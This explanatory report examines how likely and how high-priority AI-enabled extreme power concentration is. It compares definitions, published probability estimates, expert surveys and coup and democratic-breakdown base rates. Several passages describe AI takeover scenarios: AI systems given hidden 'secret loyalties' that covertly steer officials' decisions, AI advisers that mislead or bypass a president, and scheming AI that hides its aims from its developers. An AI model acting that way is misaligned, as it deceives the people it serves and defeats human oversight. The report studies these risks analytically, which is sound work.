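# Likelihood and priority of AI-enabled power concentration as a risk

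## What AI-enabled power concentration is and how risks are ranked

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence lets a small group of people gain and keep control over everyone else. In the extreme form, a handful of people, perhaps the heads of an AI company or of a government, would make the decisions that shape everyone's lives, and no election, court, strike, uprising or rival country could remove them. This differs from the better-known risk that AI systems might escape human control, because here the AI may do exactly what its operators want. Researchers on AI risk have only recently begun to treat power concentration as a separate problem, and they disagree about how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much effort it deserves compared with other dangers.

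### Power to and power over

Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes two senses of "power". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, such as getting food and shelter or building a life worth having. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over the players, since he decides how they train and who plays where, but he disempowers nobody as long as the team consents and benefits. Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power-over. On a view he draws from earlier political philosophy, having such power is enough for domination, even if the stronger party never uses it.

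Advanced AI could give people much more power in one sense while taking it away in the other. People under a generous ruler with very capable AI might be healthier and richer than anyone alive today, and so have more power-to in daily life, while having no say in how they are governed. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, but he applies it to humanity as a species, so a world under one human dictator is not disenfranchised, because a human still decides. Nearly every individual in that world has still lost all influence, which is the loss that the literature on power concentration is about.

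### Three definitions

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a tiny group can make "all of the important decisions" about what happens next. *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, from the funder Longview Philanthropy, closed in July 2026 and refers to a small group gaining "durable control over the lives of everyone else". The longest definition is in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, published in the newsletter Governing Transformative AI. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, it defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. It then sets three conditions: AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, the actor must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment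 must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

These definitions largely overlap. 80,000 Hours sets a very high bar for scope (*all* the important decisions) and treats permanence as a probable consequence, whereas Longview's definition and Stead and Hobbs's both include permanence. Stead and Hobbs require only that a majority be disempowered, so a case could qualify even if a large minority kept its influence. They also require the actor to exercise the power, which seems too strict. A ruler who could crush all opposition but had not yet done so would fail this condition, yet everyone else would already depend on his goodwill, and by the time he acted it would be too late to resist.

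A workable definition of extreme power concentration, based on what existing definitions share, is that a small group of people gains durable, unchecked control over the decisions that shape everyone else's lives, with AI as the main cause. Claims that control would be durable and unchecked need strong support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment; an account of either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail. Stead and Hobbs suggest some reasons these mechanisms might fail: a leader with loyal AI systems may no longer need the generals and senior officials who could depose him, rival countries may be unable to catch up, and values built into AI systems may outlive the person who chose them. Researchers call the result lock-in, a state of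 affairs that is extremely hard to reverse.

### Neighbouring problems

Power is already very unequal. 80,000 Hours counts over 800 million people living on less than $3 a day, three men with around $1 trillion between them, and almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world GDP, and even that overstates its share because GDP counts only the value a firm adds. The AI supply chain is much more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. Such shares could help a few firms acquire power,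 but they do not by themselves disempower a majority, and governments and competitors can still act against those firms.

Surveys can group power concentration with economic inequality. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its example is three large AI corporations that sell data to a government for surveillance. An expert could rate that category as very serious because of the gap between rich and poor countries, yet think permanent rule by a few people is almost impossible.

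In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses AI to seize a state illegitimately. This falls short of a human takeover, in which they go on to control the world using AI that obeys them. After a coup, other states remain and can compete, take in refugees or intervene. 80,000 Hours argues that seizing even the strongest government would fall short, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions. A coup in the United States or China might still be a large step towards a human takeover if that country also led in AI.

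Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence that can happen without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing to take part. In the United States, around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the loss spreads from the economy to politics and culture, since firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape policy and opinion. In the milder version, people stay comfortable while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In the severe version, AI systems outbid them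 for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

This process could leave a few humans in power, in which case it overlaps with power concentration, but it could also leave none. 80,000 Hours distinguishes the two because under power concentration some humans always hold power, and they may have seized it suddenly and deliberately.

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend take control from humans. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, but AGI that reliably does what the person in charge wants (operator-aligned AI) removes that danger and gives the people who control it the means to take over. Not everyone finds the distinction useful. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, reports in *New 80k problem profile* that some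 researchers expect real cases to mix human and AI power-seeking, and that some think most of the future's value is lost either way.

### Hard cases

If a president holds every formal power but signs whatever his AI advisers draft, Weber's clause about resistance suggests testing who holds power by what happens when he wants something they do not recommend. If his order goes through, he holds the power and has only delegated it. If the systems stall, mislead or bypass him in pursuit of their own ends, it is an AI takeover, even though he keeps his formal powers. The test works poorly when the advisers have already shaped what he wants, because the conflict never arises. Bales considers a version of this for humanity as a whole and declines to call it disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

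The AI advisers might also serve someone other than the people they advise. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional council of officials and executives whose AI systems all run on one company's technology and covertly steer decisions in that company's favour. Most of the council members are figureheads for other people. A hidden disposition of this kind, in a system that appears to behave as intended, is called a secret loyalty. Its effect is ordinary human power concentration, except that the people in power are hidden.

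An oligarchy of a thousand people fits the definition if everyone else has no means of contesting its decisions, since a thousand out of eight billion is only one person in eight million. Hadshar notes that researchers differ on whether to worry mainly about one or a few rulers or also about hundreds or thousands. The number probably matters more for severity than for classification, because a thousand rulers can check one another and will hold a wider range of values than a single ruler. It also affects probability, since there are more ways to reach a ruling class of a thousand than a dictatorship of one. Comparing two estimates therefore requires knowing how large a ruling group the forecasters had in mind.

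The definitions differ most on whether to include a democracy that outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a country with 5% of the world's people comes to produce nearly all of the world's output, and its citizens keep their votes. Stead and Hobbs would probably count this, because a country can be their "single actor" and 95% of people would have lost most of their influence. 80,000 Hours treats it as a step towards rule by a handful of people, which would follow only if the country were already highly centralised or a small group later seized it. The second reading better fits a definition about small groups of *people*, although the distinction may matter little to foreigners. Outgrowing the world would also be hard. According to 80,000 Hours, the country would need more than half of world GDP to begin with, a willingness to forgo gains from trade, enough internal discipline to stop its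 technology from spreading, and no fear that a domestic faction would later do the same at home.

### Why AI might do this

The argument rests on two drivers. First, AI labour can replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, by 80,000 Hours' figures, and each of them could refuse, leak, strike or quit. Longview Philanthropy calls the loss of this safeguard "coalition substitution". Soldiers, judges and civil servants can object to an order, and their automated replacements may not. Second, once AI systems can do the research that improves AI systems, whoever gets there first may pull further ahead with each round of improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small initial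 lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same curve. For example, if output doubles every year, a group six months ahead always produces about 1.4 times as much as its rival. If output doubles every six months, the same lead means twice as much output, and if it doubles every three months, four times as much. Either driver could fail, because people may keep some tasks that AI cannot do, and the gains from automated research may shrink quickly enough for laggards to catch up.

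### A short history of the idea

Concern about AI-enabled power concentration predates the current wave of AI. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, gave a breakthrough in AI as one possible route, and suggested that surveillance and similar technologies might make it perpetually stable. He saw advantages, such as an end to arms races, but noted that a bad singleton would have no other states to lose people to, compete with or imitate, as badly run states do today.

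The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion from the history of totalitarian regimes. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argued that their weak point is succession, because a regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it, and contact with freer and richer countries demoralises them. He therefore feared any technology that helps to solve the succession problem, and any movement towards world government, which would remove the outside example. His 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" guessed that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more, and he repeated this figure in a post on Econlib (2008). AI is relevant to his argument because a government run by AI systems might preserve a dictator's values after the dictator dies. An earlier 80,000 Hours profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*,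 drew on Caplan's chapter.

Papers published in 2025 moved the discussion from types of regime to mechanisms. Besides *Gradual Disempowerment*, they included *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, on how a small group could seize a state, and *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, on governments that live off AI revenue and lose their reason to serve citizens. Hadshar's profile tried to cover all of this, but she warns against reading it as a consensus. In her announcement of the profile, she writes that some colleagues mostly fear deliberate seizure of power, while others mostly fear economic forces. Within the first group, some focus on company heads and others on heads of state.

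### How to rank a risk

Deciding whether such a danger deserves priority takes a common measure. The simplest is expected harm:

Expected harm = probability of the outcome × how bad it would be

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. If permanent rule by a few people counts as one, the harm would be enormous, so even a modest probability of it makes the expected harm large.

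Expected harm does not tell anyone where an extra year of work would help most. For that, many people in this field use three factors set out in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours credits earlier work by the foundation Open Philanthropy and by the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. In the quantitative version the factors are:

Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

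Tractability (or solvability) = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources

Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ one extra person or dollar

Multiplying a risk's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that one extra person or dollar does, because the intermediate units cancel. Suppose that removing a risk entirely would do 1,000 units of good, and that doubling the number of people working on it would remove a tenth of it. In a field of 50 people, a newcomer adds 2% to the effort, removes roughly 0.2% of the problem and does 2 units of good. In a field of 5,000, the same person does 0.02 units of good.

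People often apply the framework informally, giving each factor a rough score, which makes it easy to count the same thing twice. Someone might call a problem tractable because hardly anyone has tried the obvious solutions, then give it further credit for being neglected. Following the formulas strictly guards against this.

For a risk, as opposed to a harm already under way, scale is the expected harm that a complete solution would prevent, so probability directly affects the ranking. If two people agree on the severity, tractability and neglectedness of extreme power concentration, but one thinks it is ten times as likely, that person should value work against it ten times as highly.

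## Published estimates of how likely it is

Very few people have published a probability for extreme power concentration, and their estimates cover quite different events. One is for the head of an AI company becoming dictator, another is for a coup in the United States, and a third combines dictatorship with a slow loss of human influence. Most of these estimates have no deadline. Surveys have deadlines and hundreds of respondents, but their questions cover broader or milder events. Comparing two estimates therefore requires checking the event, deadline and conditions for each.

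### Estimates from individuals

The most direct estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) reports the team's guesses, from 2% to 20%, for the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator, given that humanity avoids an AI takeover. Kastner sets no deadline and does not say how many people guessed or where most of the guesses fell. The range shows how much the team disagrees and is not a margin of error. Kastner does not report its midpoint, 11%, as anyone's view.

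The 2% to 20% range covers only one kind of ruler. Kastner says the probability would be higher if it included a group seizing power together, and names the heads of state of the United States and China as other people who might seize power. The team's figures for human takeover as a whole should therefore be higher, though the essay gives no estimate of how much higher.

Most of the essay is a story in which a CEO secretly trains his company's AI systems to be loyal to him. The story assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its CEO wants power and takes the opportunity. The estimate doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it covers any route by which a CEO might become dictator. Even if the story is convincing, it shows only that one route might work, and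 a reader who finds it far-fetched could still accept a figure in the range.

Kastner has doubts about the story too, and says the first assumption "might very well be false". It seems to conflict with the second, since it is hard to see how developers could instil the right goals in a system if they cannot tell what goals it has. Kastner also thinks a CEO takeover is less likely if alignment is so difficult that it requires a government-coordinated slowdown, because officials would then probably be overseeing what happens inside the companies.

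In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%. He called the number "very made up" and said his probability of AI takeover was about the same. He did not specify a time frame.

He explained roughly how he gets to 10%. Some steps seem fairly likely to him: a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI, their CEOs will face few effective checks, and those CEOs will want somewhat more power than they have. Other steps seem less likely than not. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as instilling a secret loyalty in the AI, before the world had put safeguards in place. For the plan to work, the executive would then have to get the loyalty into a sprawling set of military systems, despite inspections by contractors and the armed forces, and be confident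 that the AI is not secretly misaligned.

Davidson suggested treating this as two steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16% for both. The other ingredients, which are fairly likely, would need a joint probability of around 60% to bring that down to 10%. As he talked, he began to think the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the head of state, and perhaps the two risks should be added. If each had a 10% chance, the total would be close to 20%. Since this change might double the estimate, it is only good to within a factor of two or so, and Davidson does not claim more precision than that.

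His 10% also leaves out other countries. He thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the remaining checks on his own power, because their leaders have already completed at least half the steps. He gives no number for this risk, and notes that in China such a coup might amount to cementing the existing system. A coup in the United States is also not the same as a human takeover. Davidson thinks a country where one person holds total power would be more inclined and better able to dominate the rest of the world, but he does not estimate how often a coup would lead to that.

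The highest figure comes from a participant in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who gave a probability of about 40% to an outcome like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy. The participant gave roughly 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI, meaning AI that hides its real aims from its developers, once safeguards are in place. The 40% is difficult to use as an estimate of power concentration because gradual disempowerment might leave no human in charge, and democracy could be lost to an ordinary authoritarian government that other countries can still resist. Someone could consistently give 40% to the combined set of outcomes and 2% to lasting rule by a small group.

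Another participant in that discussion thought concentrated power was close to certain if China won the AI race and less likely if the United States did, but said they were not an expert on Chinese politics. This estimate is also conditional, so converting it to an overall probability requires estimating how likely each country is to win.

A sceptical commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle political manipulation by a secretly loyal AI could raise the odds of a CEO becoming de facto world dictator by more than a factor of ten. The commenter thought the odds without a secret loyalty were so small that even a tenfold increase would not make success likely, but gave no starting figure and called this a low-confidence guess. A tenfold increase in the odds would turn a 0.1% chance into about 1%, and a 2% chance into about 17%. Any starting probability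 below about 9% would stay below an even chance, so the comment rules out very little. It also covers only this kind of manipulation, and the commenter accepted that a loyal AI could cause trouble in many other ways.

Older estimates are even harder to compare with these. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a lasting world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years, which is about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. But he feared new technology, so he might well put more of the risk in some centuries than in others. The outcome he describes does not require AI, and it would exclude a dictatorship that let people live comfortably and mostly left them alone.

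| Who gave the estimate | Event | Probability | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the AI Futures Project | A CEO uses AI to become dictator | 2% to 20% | No AI takeover | None stated |
| Davidson, on AXRP | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | About 10% | None stated | None stated |
| A participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* | Gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and loss of democracy | About 40% | None stated | None stated |
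| Caplan | A world totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | 5% | None stated | Emerges within 1,000 years |

### Converting a conditional estimate

The first two rows of the table look as if they roughly agree, but one of them is conditional on avoiding an AI takeover and the other is not. The conversion is simple:

P(CEO becomes dictator) = P(no AI takeover) × P(CEO becomes dictator, given no AI takeover)

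This leaves aside cases in which a CEO takes power and AI systems later take it from him. With Davidson's figure of 10% for AI takeover, the probability of no AI takeover is 90%, and the AI Futures Project's range becomes 1.8% to 18%. The range becomes 1% to 10% for someone who puts AI takeover at 50%, and 0.4% to 4% for someone who puts it at 80%. Someone can therefore give a low unconditional estimate because they are pessimistic about misalignment, without having any more faith in courts, boards or voters.

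Davidson's 10% can be converted the other way, into the chance of a coup if there is no AI takeover. Assuming a coup and an AI takeover never both happen, that chance is 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%, which is close to the middle of the AI Futures Project's range.

The two estimates are still about different events. Davidson includes coups by a head of state, and he counts the seizure of a single country. If half of the coups he has in mind were by company heads, and half of those led to control of the world, his 11% would become about 3%, near the bottom of the range instead of the middle. These fractions are invented for illustration, but guesses of this size change the comparison far more than the correction for AI takeover does.

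The condition may also be hard to apply. Kastner points out that a CEO seizing power with obedient AI would look much the same from the outside as an AI exploiting the CEO before turning on him. Observers might not know for years which had happened.

### What surveys of experts have found

The expert study that grouped power concentration with economic inequality is the main survey to ask for probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see the rest of the panel's answers and anonymous reasons, and then revise their own answers. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they had some expertise in, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the period to 2030. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks.

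On average, the experts gave "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. The estimate falls to 11% with pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The category ranked fourth of the 24 by average severity, just behind dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks.

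The 18% figure covers more than the chance of lasting rule by a few people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study, explains that harm could count as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The full guidance to experts included "authoritarian lock-in" at this level, but a large financial loss caused by a few dominant companies would also count, and the published average does not separate the two. The researchers were unsure whether lock-in belonged at the level of a million deaths or nearer to a hundred million.

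The experts' estimates were also consistently high, above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for 18 of them. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of global catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. The higher threshold explains some of the gap. Differences between the respondents may explain some of it too, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

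In a comment on Slattery's post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk, not only AI. If they would barely change, the experts may have blamed AI for dangers that would exist without it. This is a particular concern for power concentration, because democracies broke down long before AI. If an expert would put the chance of a collapse of democratic norms at 15% without advanced AI, an answer of 18% would mean that AI adds only three percentage points.

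The same study also asked every expert which three risks worried them most over the five years. Power centralization was the second most common choice, at 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts chose power centralization nearly twice as often as chance. The 23.5% is a share of experts and doesn't measure the same thing as the 18%, although the two figures are close. Experts might have chosen power centralization because they thought it was likely, or because it would be hard to reverse even if it was improbable. Some risks ranked very differently by concern and by severity. For example, overreliance on AI was eighth by concern and twentieth by severity.

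The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, about a third of which covered only the survey's first two sections. Respondents used a slider to estimate how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, the most advanced AI of the day, in 2035, from two or three at one end to dozens at the other. Of those who answered, 46% chose the side with fewer actors and 54% the side with more. Opinions were polarised, with only 10% near the middle.

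The 46% concerns who can build AI rather than who rules, and it is not a probability either. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no question about the chance that somebody seizes power. Two or three developers could all remain subject to the law and keep one another in check. The AI Futures Project thinks a single group would find it harder to act against the government and civil society when several teams stay close together. So the concentrated end of CFR's scale includes some scenarios in which a CEO takeover is relatively unlikely.

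Other answers are slightly more relevant to power concentration. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, report that 75% expect companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and that only 5% expect domestic institutions to keep up with AI. However, a firm could gain a good deal of leverage and still have far less power than a government. The 68% who expect productivity gains to be concentrated include both people who expect the gains to go to advanced economies and people who expect them to go to a small number of private actors. Only the second answer has much to do with rule by a few.

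CFR recruited respondents from its own members and an international network of foreign policy institutes, and did not intend the sample to be representative. Among those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old. Sixty-one percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and older. A younger sample might have produced a majority that expected concentration.

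### How much weight the numbers can take

The individual estimates come from a small and closely connected group. Kastner thanks Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for feedback and says that the essay draws heavily on their *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson's 10% falls inside the AI Futures Project's range, but because of these connections, the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. For example, if both have overestimated how far one AI company is likely to pull ahead of the rest, both figures will be too high. Selection probably also raises the published estimates, because people who think a risk is negligible seldom spend months studying it and then publish a probability.

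None of these forecasts has been tested, because the earliest deadline is 2030 and most have no deadline. An estimate without a deadline is almost impossible to test, since reaching 2040 without such an event would not show that Davidson's 10% was too high. A single dated forecast would also reveal little about the forecaster's accuracy, because an event with a 10% probability usually does not happen. Forecasters normally demonstrate their accuracy over many questions, but no questions of this kind have been resolved, so they have had no chance to learn from their errors. The Delphi researchers found that experts disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with some history, such as cybercrime, and thought the lack of historical base rates made such estimates especially hard to calibrate.

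It may not be obvious whether extreme power concentration has happened. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems help select the candidates and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. This happens without a coup on any particular day. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about that country and still disagree about whether power had become extremely concentrated, so anyone writing a forecasting question about it would need to define in advance what would count.

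The individual figures seem to be reasonable evidence that some people who have thought hard about the mechanisms do not consider the risk negligible. They are too rough to settle whether power concentration is more or less likely than a misaligned AI takeover. Davidson's two figures are about equal. The participant who gave 40% thought the human and gradual outcomes were about four times as likely as a direct AI takeover, but most of that difference could come from how much the 40% includes.

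### Making the case without a number

Some arguments for taking the risk seriously do not depend on a probability. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar mostly argues that it is hard to be confident that things will go well. She accepts that extreme power concentration would go far beyond anything in the past, and says she would not be very concerned about it if AI never advanced beyond its current level. She worries about an economy in which human labour has no value, because she thinks the change would be so large that nobody should feel sure existing institutions will survive it. On AI and public understanding, she claims only that things could get much worse, and that the consequences would be serious enough to justify more work.

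This avoids false precision, but it makes the risk harder to rank. Someone who gives institutions a 99% chance of surviving and someone who gives them a 50% chance could both say they are not sure, yet the second thinks failure is fifty times as likely as the first does. Readers would learn more from a rough range, even one as wide as the AI Futures Project's.

Hadshar's view is difficult to turn into a number, however, because it covers a wide range of outcomes. She expects seizures of power, growing inequality of wealth and a weakening of people's ability to understand events to work together, and the result could be anything from a handful of rulers to a fairly broad set of powerful organisations. A probability would need a cut-off somewhere in that range. She says that she and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are, and that she gives more weight than he does to economic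 forces and public understanding. His 10% for a coup would therefore miss some of the outcomes that worry her, including the one in which elections continue.

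## What the record of coups and democratic breakdown says about the odds

Forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often a type of event has happened in the past, and then consider what is special about the new case. Nobody has ever held durable, unchecked control over the whole world, so extreme power concentration has a base rate of zero. Coups and democratic breakdowns are the closest events with a record long enough to estimate a base rate, but they are much milder. The best-known coup dataset, for example, counts a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for a week.

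Calculating a base rate requires a reference class, the group of past cases to which the new case is assumed to belong. The United States could be grouped with all countries since 1950, with rich and long-established democracies, or with democracies whose institutions are already weakening. The resulting estimates range from under 1% to more than 50%, depending mostly on the choice of class.

### Counting coups

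Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, built the dataset that most researchers use. On the project's website, Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Their original count was 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. A later version, *Powell-Thyne coup data*, runs to September 2015 and has 474 attempts and 236 successes. By 2024 the totals had reached 491 and 245. Subtracting one version from the next gives a rough rate for each period:

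| Period | Attempts | Attempts per year | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 2010 | 457 | 7.5 | 227 | 50% |
| 2011 to September 2015 | 17 | 3.6 | 9 | 53% |
| September 2015 to 2024 | 17 | 1.8 | 9 | 53% |

Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and were also high in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. There were almost three dozen in the decade to 2010, compared with about 420 in the half-century before it, or more than eight a year. Coups have therefore become much rarer, but an attempt still succeeds about half the time. Differences between versions of the dataset are approximate because the authors revise old entries as well as adding new ones. They logged an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions are coming.

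Coup attempts cluster in a few places. Bolivia has had 23, Argentina 20 and Sudan 17, while Europe had only about a dozen up to 2010, or 2.6% of the total. A worldwide average therefore describes few countries well.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists many more events, 1,161 between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that the authorities stopped before anyone acted. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Even 41% is probably too high, because plots that collapse in private never reach a dataset.

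The Cline Center also accepts plotters from outside the state, and it counts attacks on a legislature or court as well as on the executive. In *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), it classified the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted dissident coup and an attempted auto-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally takes over the powers of other branches. The event does not fit Powell and Thyne's definition, since the aim was to keep the sitting president in office. If the head of an AI company seized a government, the Cline Center could count it as a dissident coup, a category that includes plots by business owners. Powell and Thyne's definition would exclude it unless that person had allies inside the state, so their record may be a poor guide to takeovers by companies.

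### Leaders who dismantle democracy from office

Many democracies end without anyone removing the leader. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* studies both coups and "autocoups", in which leaders extend their own rule. A dataset limited to removals misses autocoups. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, compared three ways of measuring when a democracy has ended. By the Polity index, which starts in the early nineteenth century, coups caused 44% of breakdowns and incumbents caused 49%. By Freedom House's ratings, which start in 1972, coups caused 23% and incumbents caused 76%. War and invasion caused most of the rest.

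The difference is partly due to the period covered. Treisman found that incumbents now end more democracies than soldiers do, mainly because coups have declined steeply. He did not find that incumbents had become unusually destructive by historical standards, although his data stop around 2020.

More recent figures look worse. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, V-Dem Institute, 2026) counts 44 countries undergoing autocratization at the end of 2025, home to 41% of the world's people. Autocratization here means a measurable decline in democratic quality, whether or not it ends in dictatorship. The report records an episode when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1. This method catches slow erosion that no coup dataset would register, but it also puts very different cases on one list. Britain, included largely because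 freedom of expression and the media has declined, appears alongside Myanmar and Afghanistan.

Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54%) have since ceased to be democracies. These episodes are still under way, so the long-run failure rate may be different. South Korea left the list after its democracy survived the president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024, and Türkiye left because its decline had ended in a stable autocracy. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years, so their outcomes are not yet known.

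The United States is one of those 13. For the first time in over 50 years, Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, though they find its elections largely unaffected so far. Since 2000, they record only six one-year falls on their liberal democracy index larger than the US one, five after military coups and one after a self-coup in Tunisia.

### Wealth and age

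Rich democracies have survived far better than poor ones. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues, 1996) covers 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and counts 40 transitions to dictatorship. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000 had a 12% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. The chance fell to 6% between $1,000 and $2,000, 3% between $2,000 and $4,000, and 1% between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy in the study fell with an income per person above $6,055 (roughly $14,000 today), Argentina's level in 1975.

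Türkiye and Hungary are now the usual counterexamples. Both were above the threshold when their democracies declined, and V-Dem classed both as electoral autocracies at the end of 2025. Whether they refute the finding depends partly on the definition of democracy. Przeworski and colleagues call a regime democratic if the opposition has some chance of winning an election and taking office, so an opposition victory in Hungary would suggest that democracy there had never fallen by their definition. V-Dem also considers whether the press is free and elections are fair, and a country can fail those tests even if its government could still lose an election.

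Age seems to protect democracies as well. Treisman found that both economic development and a long democratic history are associated with democratic survival, and Hungary's democracy dates only from 1990. But Venezuela's democracy had lasted about four decades before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled it, so age doesn't guarantee survival either. Democracy has almost never broken down in countries that have both wealth and a long democratic history.

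Treisman used these patterns to estimate the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that the figure reached almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and was below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Compared with the 2016 US figure, the estimated risk was 78 times higher in Weimar Germany in 1932 (less than 3%) and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972 (less than 7%). Both democracies collapsed the following year, so such a model can give little warning about a particular country.

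The model's inputs are income, growth, political history and the politics of neighbouring countries. None of these would have changed much for the United States by 2025, so the model would probably give a similar figure after the steep decline that V-Dem measured. In the published version of his paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) still called the probability of breakdown extremely low. Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited* notes that his analysis does not rule out a considerable loss of democratic quality short of breakdown.

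It is also unclear whether wealth itself protects countries. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything fixed about the country, such as its early history, and found that the link between income and democracy disappeared. Rich countries' histories may have produced both their wealth and their durable institutions. This hardly matters for predicting next year's risk in Denmark, whose history won't change, but it matters a good deal for AI, because an economy that AI makes ten times richer would not necessarily become any safer from a coup.

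### A worked base rate

None of the following twenty rich democracies had a successful coup from 1986 to 2025: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. That is 20 × 40 = 800 country-years. Each country had been a democracy for at least 25 years by 1986, counting West Germany as Germany, and V-Dem still classes all twenty as democracies.

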